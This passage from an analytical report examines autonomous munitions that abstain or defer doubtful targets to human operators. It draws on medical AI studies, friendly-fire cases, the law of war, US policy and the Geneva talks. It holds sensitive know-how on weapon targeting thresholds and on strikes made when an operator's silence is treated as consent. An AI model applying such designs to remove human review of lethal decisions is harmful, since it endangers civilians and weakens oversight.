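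The largest test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two British screening centres, where two readers look at each case and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to that whole process, the system found about as many cancers as the readers alone. It correctly cleared 96.9 per cent of healthy women, compared with 96.1 per cent for the readers, and needed 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. The paper's summary reports a 25 per cent fall in false alarms, although these percentages imply about a fifth. The system also did better than every individual reader in at least one respect, including readers whose decisions had not been used to train it.

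That result supports the main idea of learning to defer, that people and machines make different mistakes. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later study of liver disease, found the same pattern. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early fibrosis, so a system that combined them could reduce the radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92 per cent.

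But the pattern isn't universal. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh with five commercial programs that screen for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of the programs but didn't improve the two most accurate. To find out whether a better deferral rule would have helped, they let the system choose up to ten ranges of scores and deliberately trained it on the test cases, which is normally not allowed. Even then it gained almost nothing, so no rule based on those programs' confidence scores could have made much use of the radiologists. An army should run this check before it pays for radio links and operators.

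An army can learn less from the medical tests about a change of conditions. CoDoC outperformed both the clinicians and the model in an American population that the model had not been trained on, but the researchers had first tuned it on 8,783 local cases with known diagnoses and recorded decisions. To tune the munition in the same way, an army would need data on thousands of vehicles in the new district, with confirmed identities and operators' earlier judgments.

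The clinicians' decisions were also historical. They had read the images in the normal course of their work, mostly before CoDoC existed, and the researchers simulated what would have happened if the system had sent them only some of the cases. No clinician read an image knowing that the system had deferred it, which matters only if people read deferred images differently from other images.

### How the wording of a deferral changes the answer

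*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tests whether what people are told about a model affects their judgments on the cases it defers. The study used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of them triggered by wind or heat with no animal in view. A model decided whether each picture contained an animal and deferred on about one in a hundred. The researchers showed 80 of the deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online, with either no information about the model, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

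With no message, people were right 58.4 per cent of the time. When they learned only that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9 per cent. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concluded that the picture was hard and concentrated more, though they did not test this explanation.

Showing the prediction lowered people's average accuracy from 60.2 per cent to 57.8 per cent. The harm came from the pictures the model got wrong. On those, people were right 41.9 per cent of the time when they saw only the prediction, which is worse than chance, and about half the time under the other three messages. Correct predictions had a smaller effect because people already tended to agree with the model on the pictures it got right. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

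SelectiveNet's muddled features were already a reason not to send the recogniser's guess with a doubtful picture. These results suggest that it would be safer to tell the operator only that the munition could not identify the vehicle. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data, other uses and people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test, and both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the effects of the messages otherwise varied.

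The level of accuracy may matter more than the wording. In the project's earlier records, individual volunteers were right about 96 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because different people took part and the researchers chose the 80 pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. But the people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. If this is also true of pictures of vehicles, an operator who scores 95 per cent on a normal mix could score far less on the deferred ones, even when rested and not under fire.

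### Two friendly-fire cases

Neither radiologists nor online volunteers had to decide in seconds whether to kill somebody. Soldiers have, and some of their mistakes are well documented.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which the pilots had mistaken for Iraqi Hinds. All 26 people on board died. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, discusses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). One controller on a US radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but another on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, never received that information. According to Cummings, one government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown.

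Trained experts were already making the decision, but somebody a few metres from the controller speaking to them knew the fact that would have saved the helicopters. An army could repeat this mistake with the munition. The operator who receives the picture of a doubtful lorry may sit in a different room from the officer who knows that an aid convoy is due on that road. Deferring a case to a person helps only if the system also gives that person the relevant information.

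A different kind of failure occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the Tornado's case, the system had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had very little time to question this before they fired. The software had shown them a definite but mistaken label, much as the Serengeti model showed volunteers a mistaken prediction, rather than deferring to them because of doubt. A munition using learning to defer would have decided such a case itself instead of passing it to an operator.

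We can't tell from these accidents how often people are wrong, because nobody publishes how often an operator looked twice and held fire. Cummings thinks that people are still better than learned recognisers at identifying targets consistently, but she argues that time pressure, heavy workload and incomplete information make soldiers overlook evidence, often with disastrous results. She would rather have people choose the targets and conditions beforehand, and demand proof that a weapon can identify those targets better than people would in similar circumstances. On that view, deferral is a weak safeguard, because it relies on an operator's decision in the middle of an attack.

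### Link, time and information

Deferral needs a radio link that carries the picture to the operator and the answer back. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and intermittent signals among the problems that appear when robots move from civilian to military use. A narrow link may force the munition to compress the picture, and compression removes the fine detail that distinguishes launch tubes from a stack of pipes. The army should therefore measure its operators' accuracy on pictures that have passed through the real link. Hepworth and colleagues also mention the growing number of robots per person and the possibility that a team's leader is killed.

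The operator also needs enough time to think, and the answer has to arrive while it is still useful. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres during the three-minute queue described above. When the approval arrives, the munition has to find the vehicle again and confirm that it is the same one. If another lorry has taken its place on the road, the operator has approved a strike on a vehicle that no person has looked at. An approval should therefore expire after a short time, or the munition should send a new picture before it dives.

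Designers can most easily forget the requirement that the operator have information the recogniser lacks. If a launcher and a lorry look identical under a tarpaulin, an operator who sees only the recogniser's image can't tell them apart either. Verma and Nalisnick note that the expert can outperform the best possible classifier only because the theory allows the expert extra knowledge.

An operator who sees only the picture can still improve on a poor recogniser, for instance by identifying a tractor that was missing from the training data. This may be the strongest reason to ask a person about unfamiliar objects. For ambiguous objects, the operator needs another source, such as a second drone watching from the side, a report from soldiers nearby, or a list of expected convoys. In the American mammography data, the radiologists could look at three-dimensional images that the model did not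 have. If such a source is lost in combat, the operator's accuracy on ambiguous vehicles will fall towards what the picture alone allows. This is one ordinary way that accuracy could fall from 95 per cent to 70.

### When no answer comes

At some point the munition will send the operator a picture and get no reply, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the link or the operator is busy, asleep or dead. An unanswered deferral becomes an abstention, which, as Doku points out, often means falling back on a default, so somebody has to choose that default before the flight.

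If the operator does not answer, the munition can wait and repeat the request, which works for short interruptions but burns fuel. It can treat silence as a refusal and leave the vehicle alone. It can go back to its own strike threshold, but Chow's rule would lower that threshold when the link is lost, so the army has to prevent this. Or it can treat silence as consent and strike unless the operator objects in time.

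Suppose the munitions defer on 200 vehicles with an accurate score of 0.6, so that 120 are launchers and 80 are lorries. The operator has a second drone's view of them and is right 95 per cent of the time. In the last two rows, half the requests go unanswered:

| Replies and default | Launchers struck | Lorries struck |
|---|---|---|
| Every request answered | 114 | 4 |
| Half unanswered, silence means no | 57 | 2 |
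| Half unanswered, silence means yes | 117 | 42 |

If the weapon treats the operator's silence as a no, the army hits only half the launchers it would with a perfect link, and no additional driver dies. If it treats silence as a yes, the army hits slightly more launchers than with a perfect link, but more than ten times as many lorries. A munition with no operator and a threshold of 0.9 would not have attacked any of these vehicles. Adding an operator and treating silence as a yes therefore makes the weapon more dangerous to lorry drivers, because it now attacks vehicles it had classified as too doubtful to attack by itself.

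An operator's silence gives no information about the vehicle, because it depends on the radio and the operator's workload. Both get worse under jamming, in heavy fighting and when many munitions meet unfamiliar vehicles at once. Treating silence as consent would therefore produce the most unexamined strikes when the recognisers were least reliable. It would also make the records misleading, because a log entry of "no objection from operator" looks like evidence of a human decision even if the operator never saw the picture.

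Treating an operator's silence as refusal also has a drawback. An enemy who knows the rule can jam the link to protect launchers the weapon is unsure about, and a launcher that escapes may fire on a town. Commanders will therefore be tempted to change the default. A second sensor or a more robust link would reduce the number of missed launchers without making the weapon guess what an absent operator would have said.

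The argument for consent by silence is strongest when the target is an incoming rocket. Cummings points out that even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, which is why defensive systems may have the authority to launch. The operator may have time only to veto a launch, and waiting for approval could mean that everyone at the base dies. But under this rule the machine decides and a person oversees it, so safety depends on the machine's own error rate. An army that adopted the rule for the launcher-hunter would have to test the weapon without an operator, because it would work that way whenever the link was down.

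## Legal doubt and the duty to hold fire

An attacker in doubt needs a default, as does a munition whose operator doesn't answer. Under the law of war, the attacker must treat the person or object as civilian. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule. It is also unclear whether a statistical guarantee about thousands of vehicles can remove doubt about one of them.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four provisions matter most here:

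- **Article 50(1).** An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian.
- **Article 52(3).** If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
- **Article 57(2)(a)(i).** Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol doesn't otherwise prohibit attacking it.
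- **Article 57(2)(b).** They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The United States has not joined the Protocol. The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the United States generally accepts the provisions they discuss as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

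An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Rocket launchers normally qualify by nature. A lorry can qualify by use, for example by carrying ammunition to the front, but a camera can't show what is under its tarpaulin. Even a recogniser that labelled every vehicle correctly therefore couldn't always establish whether a vehicle was a military objective.

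Article 52(3) fits the launcher-hunting munition awkwardly because it deals with objects such as schools, where it is clear what the building is but not how the enemy uses it. With a covered vehicle, the doubt is about what the object is. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too, and one of their examples is a vehicle that the attacker sees only through infrared sensors or night-vision goggles. Article 50(1) separately protects the driver.

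### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts:

1. **Gathering information** about the object and the situation around it.
2. **Assessing reliability**, which means judging how far to trust that information.
3. **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective.
4. **Individuation**, which means confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that the other three parts concern.

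For the launcher-hunting munition, people would complete the third part before the flight by deciding that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets. The munition would do much of the rest. Its camera gathers information, its score and threshold serve as a check on reliability, and it must track the chosen vehicle until it strikes.

A confidence score can serve as a check on a target only if it tracks how often the recogniser is wrong. Otherwise, the score of 0.999 that a recogniser might give a tractor is no guide to how far to trust the identification. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual lists, as its first precaution, reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. An army that chose a confidence threshold without test data would have trouble showing that it had done such a review.

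The duty concerns the attacker's conduct, not its result. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly, because they thought an absolute duty unrealistic. Feasible precautions are those practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. So a strike on the wrong target doesn't by itself prove a breach, and an army that launched an untested recogniser may have broken the rule even if it happened to hit only launchers.

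Feasibility also affects whether a munition may strike after one look. If the munition has fuel for another pass and the vehicle is standing still, another look is probably feasible, and an army that programmed the munition to skip the second look would need a reason.

### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol does not give a level of certainty. Sari collects the standards that governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have proposed, and they differ a good deal:

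| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt" |
| UK manual | Give the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Norwegian manual | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| French manual and Spanish doctrine | Have "reasonable certainty" |
| US manual | Hold an honest, good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation" |

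Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, a probability above 0.5. A vehicle with an accurate score of 0.6 would pass if the army had also done everything feasible to check it. But if the army's munitions struck a hundred such vehicles, about forty would be lorries. A soldier might face such a decision once or twice in a war, but an army that programs it into every munition can calculate the number of wrongful strikes before the first launch. That makes "more likely than not" much harder to defend.

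The ICRC and UK standards govern different actions. Under the ICRC commentary, an attacker in slight doubt must find out more, and under the UK manual, an attacker in substantial doubt must treat the target as civilian. A munition could follow both standards by scanning the target again or querying its operator when the doubt is slight, and by flying on without attacking when the doubt is substantial.

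Many lawyers reject the ICRC's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. If every vehicle leaves slight doubt, the munition has to refer each one to its operator, and every strike needs the operator's approval. If the munition can't get more information because the radio link is down and a second look wouldn't help, it has to hold fire to meet the standard.

### Certainty that varies with the stakes

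Schmitt and Schauss argue against a single threshold for all attacks. In Sari's summary of their view, the certainty an attacker needs depends on both the military advantage and the risk that misidentification poses. They express these relationships as formulas but warn against using them to make targeting decisions mechanically. They leave others, typically the "reasonable" commander, to decide when there is enough certainty.

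Chow's threshold, L/(L + M), also varies with the stakes, where L is the cost of wrongly striking a lorry and M the cost of missing a launcher. With invented costs, it gives:

| Situation | L | M | Certainty needed to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty launcher; a lorry would carry one driver | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Empty launcher; a lorry would carry thirty people | 2,970 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| Launcher about to fire on a village; one driver | 99 | 50 | 0.66 |
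| Launcher about to fire on a town; one driver | 99 | 200 | 0.33 |

The cost rule conflicts with the law in the last row, where a threshold of 0.33 lets the munition attack a vehicle that is twice as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. Norway's standard forbids this, and it is hard to see how an attacker who thinks a vehicle is probably civilian could claim reasonable certainty. An army using the cost rule would therefore also need a legal minimum threshold, and should apply whichever of the two is higher.

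If the required certainty varies with the stakes, an army that fixes one threshold before the flight has to set it for the worst mistake it can reasonably foresee. The munition would then abstain from some attacks that a commander on the spot could lawfully order.

### One vehicle and a thousand vehicles

The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the attacker is about to hit. Sari illustrates this with an example close to the launcher-hunting munition. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't settle whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry, which is the question the duty concerns.

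International judges have looked for evidence about the specific target when deciding whether an attack was lawful. In the case of Dragomir Milošević at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the appeal judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made the attacks within it lawful, and required a case-by-case assessment. In an earlier case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none.

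Selective and conformal methods provide guarantees about groups, such as all vehicles, all lorries or all strikes, not about each individual picture. They therefore do not give an army exactly what the law requires.

The weapon described earlier met its target error rate of 0.1 per cent on average, although ten of its 1,000 strikes each had a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake. Those ten vehicles might all have been under camouflage netting, which the army's own tests had shown to be a problem. If one of them turned out to be a lorry, a court would want to know what the army did to verify vehicles under netting, and the average over 1,000 strikes wouldn't show that.

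Information about a group can still help identify one of its members. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests flying it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools.

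Flying at night means that a bus hit by mistake is probably empty, but the weapon is no better at telling buses from armoured vehicles, and an empty bus is still a civilian object. Keeping away from schools makes each identification more likely to be correct, without any change to the recogniser, because the weapon encounters fewer buses. Suppose an area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, and the weapon would pick out about 10 of each. Any vehicle it picked would be as likely to be a bus as a target. If avoiding the schools leaves only 2 buses in its path, along with all 10 armoured vehicles, about 98 per cent of the vehicles it picks will be armoured.

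### Human judgement also rests on past cases

The mismatch between one vehicle and many, which seems to count against any statistical method, applies to people as well. A soldier looking through binoculars may feel certain that a vehicle is a launcher and be wrong. Others have reason to trust that certainty only because soldiers with similar training, at a similar distance and in similar light, are usually right. The law allows for error by requiring information to be reliable, not infallible.

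The munition also scores an image of the particular vehicle, unlike a gunner who shells a whole zone, and its test record shows how reliable such scores are. If 99% of the vehicles that pass its threshold are launchers, and the soldier is right 95% of the time, it would be strange to say that only the soldier had verified the target.

This is a good reply, but it depends on which past cases are counted. With the same recogniser and threshold, the share of strikes that hit launchers fell from 99 to 49 per cent when launchers went from half of all vehicles to one in a hundred. When the munition detects a covered vehicle on a road with so few launchers, somebody has to decide which of the two figures applies.

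The duty to do everything feasible largely settles which figure to use. An attacker has to use the information reasonably available, so an army that knows it is sending a munition to a road full of lorries cannot rely on a figure from a test with far fewer of them. It should use the figure of 49 per cent, which means the munition should fly on.

Soldiers have the same problem, since one who is right 95 per cent of the time on a training ground may be right less often on that road. But a soldier can take account of something nobody planned for. If a farmer lifts the tarpaulin and starts to unload hay, the soldier stops judging the vehicle by what covered vehicles usually carry. The munition can respond to the hay only if its training happened to cover what hay implies.

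Statistics can help to verify a target, but an error rate averaged over all strikes is too coarse. An army needs error rates for groups as narrow as its knowledge allows, such as vehicles under netting in one district in winter. It will often lack the data, because showing that an error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 accepted cases in each group without a mistake. If a group has too few cases, the army can program the munition to abstain on that group, provided the munition can recognise it.

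The same reasoning sometimes requires the munition to defer. According to Sari, if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, they have a duty to do so, other things being equal. This is close to the rule in learning to defer, with the added condition that human verification be feasible. Sari thinks the law may allow the machine to verify the target alone if involving a person would delay the attack until it had almost no military value. The machine would still have to be certain enough, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely harm to civilians.

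### Whose doubt counts

Lawyers disagree about whether a recogniser's numerical score can count as doubt. Sari thinks that a weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence applies the presumption of civilian status correctly, which leaves the question of whether a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances. He also cites a contrary argument by the legal scholar Damian Copeland, who reads "doubt" in rules such as Article 52(3) as referring to human thinking. Trumbull likewise holds that these duties apply to people, who cannot delegate them to machines.

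The ICRC takes a similar position. It concludes that because nobody intervenes after the weapon is switched on, people must assess the attack at that moment, and the assessment must cover every strike the weapon could make in the whole area for as long as it is active. Sari objects that there is no particular vehicle to assess at that point, so nobody can finish verifying the target. He argues that the ICRC's position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

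Under either position, an army choosing a threshold has to find out much the same thing, which is how well the threshold works in the district where the weapon will be used. If the commander must judge all possible strikes in advance, they need to know how often the weapon will err there. If the weapon does part of the verification itself and the threshold fails there, the army has not verified its targets properly.

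Correctly identifying a launcher isn't enough to make an attack on it lawful if it is parked beside a full clinic. The attacker must also compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and Sari points out that this can't happen until the weapon has chosen a target. He describes three options: people can make the assessment using information from the weapon, the weapon can make it itself, or engineers can program the weapon to break off as soon as it detects a risk to civilians.

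Under the third option, a munition would have to hold fire when people or civilian buildings were nearby, even if it had identified a launcher with 99.9 per cent confidence. It would need a separate detector for those people and buildings, with its own tests and thresholds, and a guarantee about launchers and lorries would not cover that detector's mistakes. Sari expects this option to make such weapons much less useful, particularly because civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians.

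### After the dive has begun

Sari describes verification as a continuing duty that lasts until the engagement starts. The duty to cancel or suspend in Article 57(2)(b) still applies after that and is the legal basis for an abort.

Suppose the munition dives on a vehicle at a score of 0.97, and the score drops to 0.6 as the vehicle fills the picture. It has not exactly "become apparent" that the target is civilian, because the score still favours a launcher. But nothing in the presumptions suggests that doubt stops mattering once the dive has begun. The safer design is to pull up whenever the score falls below the strike threshold, if the munition is still high enough to do so. The Harpy's automatic abort doesn't meet this need, because it responds to the loss of a radar signal, not to doubt about the target.

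A duty that depends on what becomes apparent also isn't triggered if engineers switch off the recogniser at the start of the dive, because the munition can then detect nothing new about its target. The duty to take feasible precautions probably closes this gap, since checking the target during the dive is a feasible way to avoid a mistake if the munition is capable of it.

### What the Pentagon requires

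US Directive 3000.09 comes closer than the Protocol to giving instructions for a machine. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original version in 2012, reproduces the text with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive requires armed forces to design and test a weapon so that it completes engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

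These are the same two actions as aborting and deferring, but the trigger is a limit on the engagement rather than doubt about the target. A munition that misidentifies a lorry with high confidence can attack it within the permitted time and area without breaking this rule. A commander could perhaps include a minimum confidence score among the "operational constraints", and a munition that didn't reach it would then have to abort or defer. The directive permits that reading but doesn't call for such a limit.

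Its other provisions deal with reliability mainly through people and procedures. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" this, and Scharre calls the new wording softer. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, expected surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that senior officials approved. After the weapon enters service, officials must also watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests. These are sensible responses to distribution shift, but they work over months, and a weapon's surroundings can change overnight, for example when it snows.

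The directive also includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Under one of them, systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it should be possible to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This is the closest the directive comes to self-monitoring, but it doesn't mention confidence scores. A recogniser that mislabels a lorry with high confidence may show no unusual behaviour until the strike.

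A June 2026 memorandum ordered an updated directive. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group works from a draft that it revises between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of a weapon if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also lists measures that states should take, several of which affect a weapon that abstains:

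- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- test it in realistic simulations of its surroundings;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

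The second measure would give a munition that has abstained on every vehicle a safer way to end its flight than attacking a secondary target. The last measure could conflict with letting a fleet adjust its threshold after each strike to keep wrongful strikes rare. If the threshold counts as a mission parameter, a person would have to approve significant changes to it. As a compromise, the fleet could raise its threshold automatically but need a person's approval to lower it.

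By July 2026 the group had turned its draft into a report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, supports the July draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. The ICRC urges governments to keep the draft's ban on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit, its measures for human judgement and control, and its requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable surroundings. It also defends a requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable.

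The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Negotiators had removed the second rule from earlier drafts. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A recogniser could identify the bus perfectly both times without establishing whether it was a lawful target. The restriction would remove most of this doubt about use. A munition that hunts launchers would comply, and its remaining problem would be telling a launcher from a lorry, which is what recognisers are supposed to do.

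The group circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026 and, according to a United Nations transcript, adopted its final report by consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, put the number of countries at 128. Not all of them think they agreed to anything new. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says it understands the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standards beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct control.

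The treaty's Review Conference in November 2026 then gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty straight away.

### No explicit duty to measure uncertainty

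Neither the 2023 directive nor the December 2025 Geneva text requires a weapon to estimate its own uncertainty, or to hold fire when that uncertainty is high. The ICRC's account of the July draft mentions no such requirement, though governments could still change the wording before September. The phrase "adequately reliable" comes closest, but an army could meet that standard without giving the weapon a confidence score, by testing it thoroughly and then restricting where it flies.

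The Protocol doesn't mention machines that measure doubt, but the duty to do everything feasible may require their use in some cases. Suppose tests show that a munition's score reliably separates its correct identifications from its mistakes, and that checking the score takes a fraction of a second. An army that ignored the score would be giving up an easy way to spare lorry drivers, and would struggle to argue that using it was not feasible. The case for requiring the score is much weaker if nobody has tested it in conditions like those of the attack.

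## The argument for weapons that abstain

If tests show that a munition's confidence score works, the law may sometimes require an army to use it. Supporters of such weapons go further and argue that machines able to hold fire would do less wrongful harm than the soldiers and weapons they replaced. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many unlawful or mistaken strikes happen because somebody attacked on doubtful evidence.
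2. A machine can detect when its own evidence is doubtful.
3. It can then hold fire at a lower cost than a frightened soldier, because it has no life to protect.
4. Adding this ability to a weapon changes nothing else about how armies fight.

So weapons that abstain would reduce wrongful harm.

Supporters rarely state the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it. A weapon can make fewer mistakes per strike and still kill more civilians if armies use it more often.

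The argument draws on two proposals. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed software that permits force only when all the conditions on a list are met. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian defence researchers, want weapons that strike as ordered unless they recognise something protected.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that robots could follow the law of war better than people do. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* lists six reasons he gives. The most relevant to abstention is that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can risk being destroyed to move closer to an unclear target and gather information, whereas a frightened soldier tends to shoot first. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information from more sources, to feel no fear or hatred, and to report crimes by the soldiers around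 them. He thinks they would also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the human habit of ignoring information that contradicts what one expected to see.

With US Army funding, Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that performs it. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor checks four things:

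1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** No active rule may forbid the attack. Some of these rules come from the law of war, such as the protection of hospitals, and others from the orders for the mission.
3. **Obligations.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack.
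4. **Proportionality.** The software searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected damage within a limit, which is higher for more important targets.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. The third check makes the governor stricter than the law by blocking lawful attacks that no order requires. When a target fails the first check, the design lets the robot manoeuvre for a better view, which is one of the few features that give abstention a practical effect.

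Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that would otherwise have attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The researchers had invented the weapons' effects and the limits on damage for the demonstration.

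These trials show that software can apply rules to facts it has received. In both, the simulated drone had already identified the enemy correctly and with confidence, so they didn't test the design's assumption that a machine can detect its own uncertainty. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype that advises people about their responsibility before a mission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use his architecture, since researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such projects.

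### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* that Arkin's governor is designed to do too much, because software that reasons about everything the law permits, including proportionality, can introduce fatal errors of its own. They call his approach "maximally just" and propose a "minimally-just" alternative, MinAI, which only has to recognize what a weapon must not hit.

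People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon carries a recogniser for a short list of protected things, including the Red Cross symbol, sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If one of them appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon abandons the attack, follows a failsafe instruction and records what happened. Galliott and Scholz have in mind cases like a missile strike on a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing.

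They describe a concept and report no prototype or trial. They say governments should test the idea, share the data and code, and perhaps make it a recommended standard in the legal reviews of new weapons.

In the conference version, *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott claim that such a system "will never" act to harm protected people. This is true of the added component, which can only refuse an attack, but the weapon carrying it will still hit a hospital if the recogniser misses the red cross on the roof.

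MinAI also handles doubt differently from the governor. Suppose smoke covers half the roof, and the recogniser gives a score of 0.4 for a red cross when the threshold is 0.5. The weapon strikes, because it hasn't recognised anything protected. Under the governor, doubt about the target prevents the strike. A MinAI weapon that spares an object isn't abstaining, in the terms used earlier, because it has classified the object as protected. Engineers could make the two designs behave more alike by lowering the threshold to 0.05, so that even a low score for a red cross stopped the attack, but the weapon would then fail to attack more lawful targets.

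A painted symbol may not show up on a seeker that senses heat or radar echoes. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) questions whether the present emblem still suits an age of long-range weapons, and considers protective signs that work across several frequencies. Without such signs, MinAI protects only hospitals whose markings the weapon's sensor can detect.

### How many mistakes come from doubt

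There is good evidence that soldiers often misidentify targets. According to Trabucco and Heller, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and accounted for 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that US forces lost. They cite research that attributes 80 to 85 per cent of such accidents to human cognitive errors. They also report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan.

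These figures don't show that the soldiers were in doubt, and some of the psychology that Trabucco and Heller cite suggests that many weren't. Tank gunners expect to meet the enemy, so they concentrate on the features that make an unknown vehicle look hostile. In one set of experiments, people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to see a gun in somebody else's hand. A soldier who makes either mistake may feel quite sure.

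A supporter could answer that the soldier's feelings don't matter, because the evidence was weak and a machine without the soldier's expectations would have scored it as weak. This is a reasonable answer, but a recogniser's scores also depend on how common launchers were where it was calibrated. If they were common there, it will be overconfident on a road where they are rare.

Other wrongful strikes involve no doubt about the target. A commander who shells a hospital on purpose knows what it is, and an old map may mark a school as a barracks and give no reason for doubt. MinAI might prevent some of the attacks based on bad maps, provided the building carries a sign that the weapon can recognise. It would do little to prevent deliberate attacks, because a commander willing to bomb a hospital can switch the feature off or order a weapon without it.

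So the first premise holds for only some wrongful strikes, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Confident mistakes

Recognisers can assign high confidence to wrong answers, as the tests on unfamiliar data showed, and a weapon relying on such an answer won't hold fire. The usual reply is that people also make confident mistakes, so the machine only has to do better than they do.

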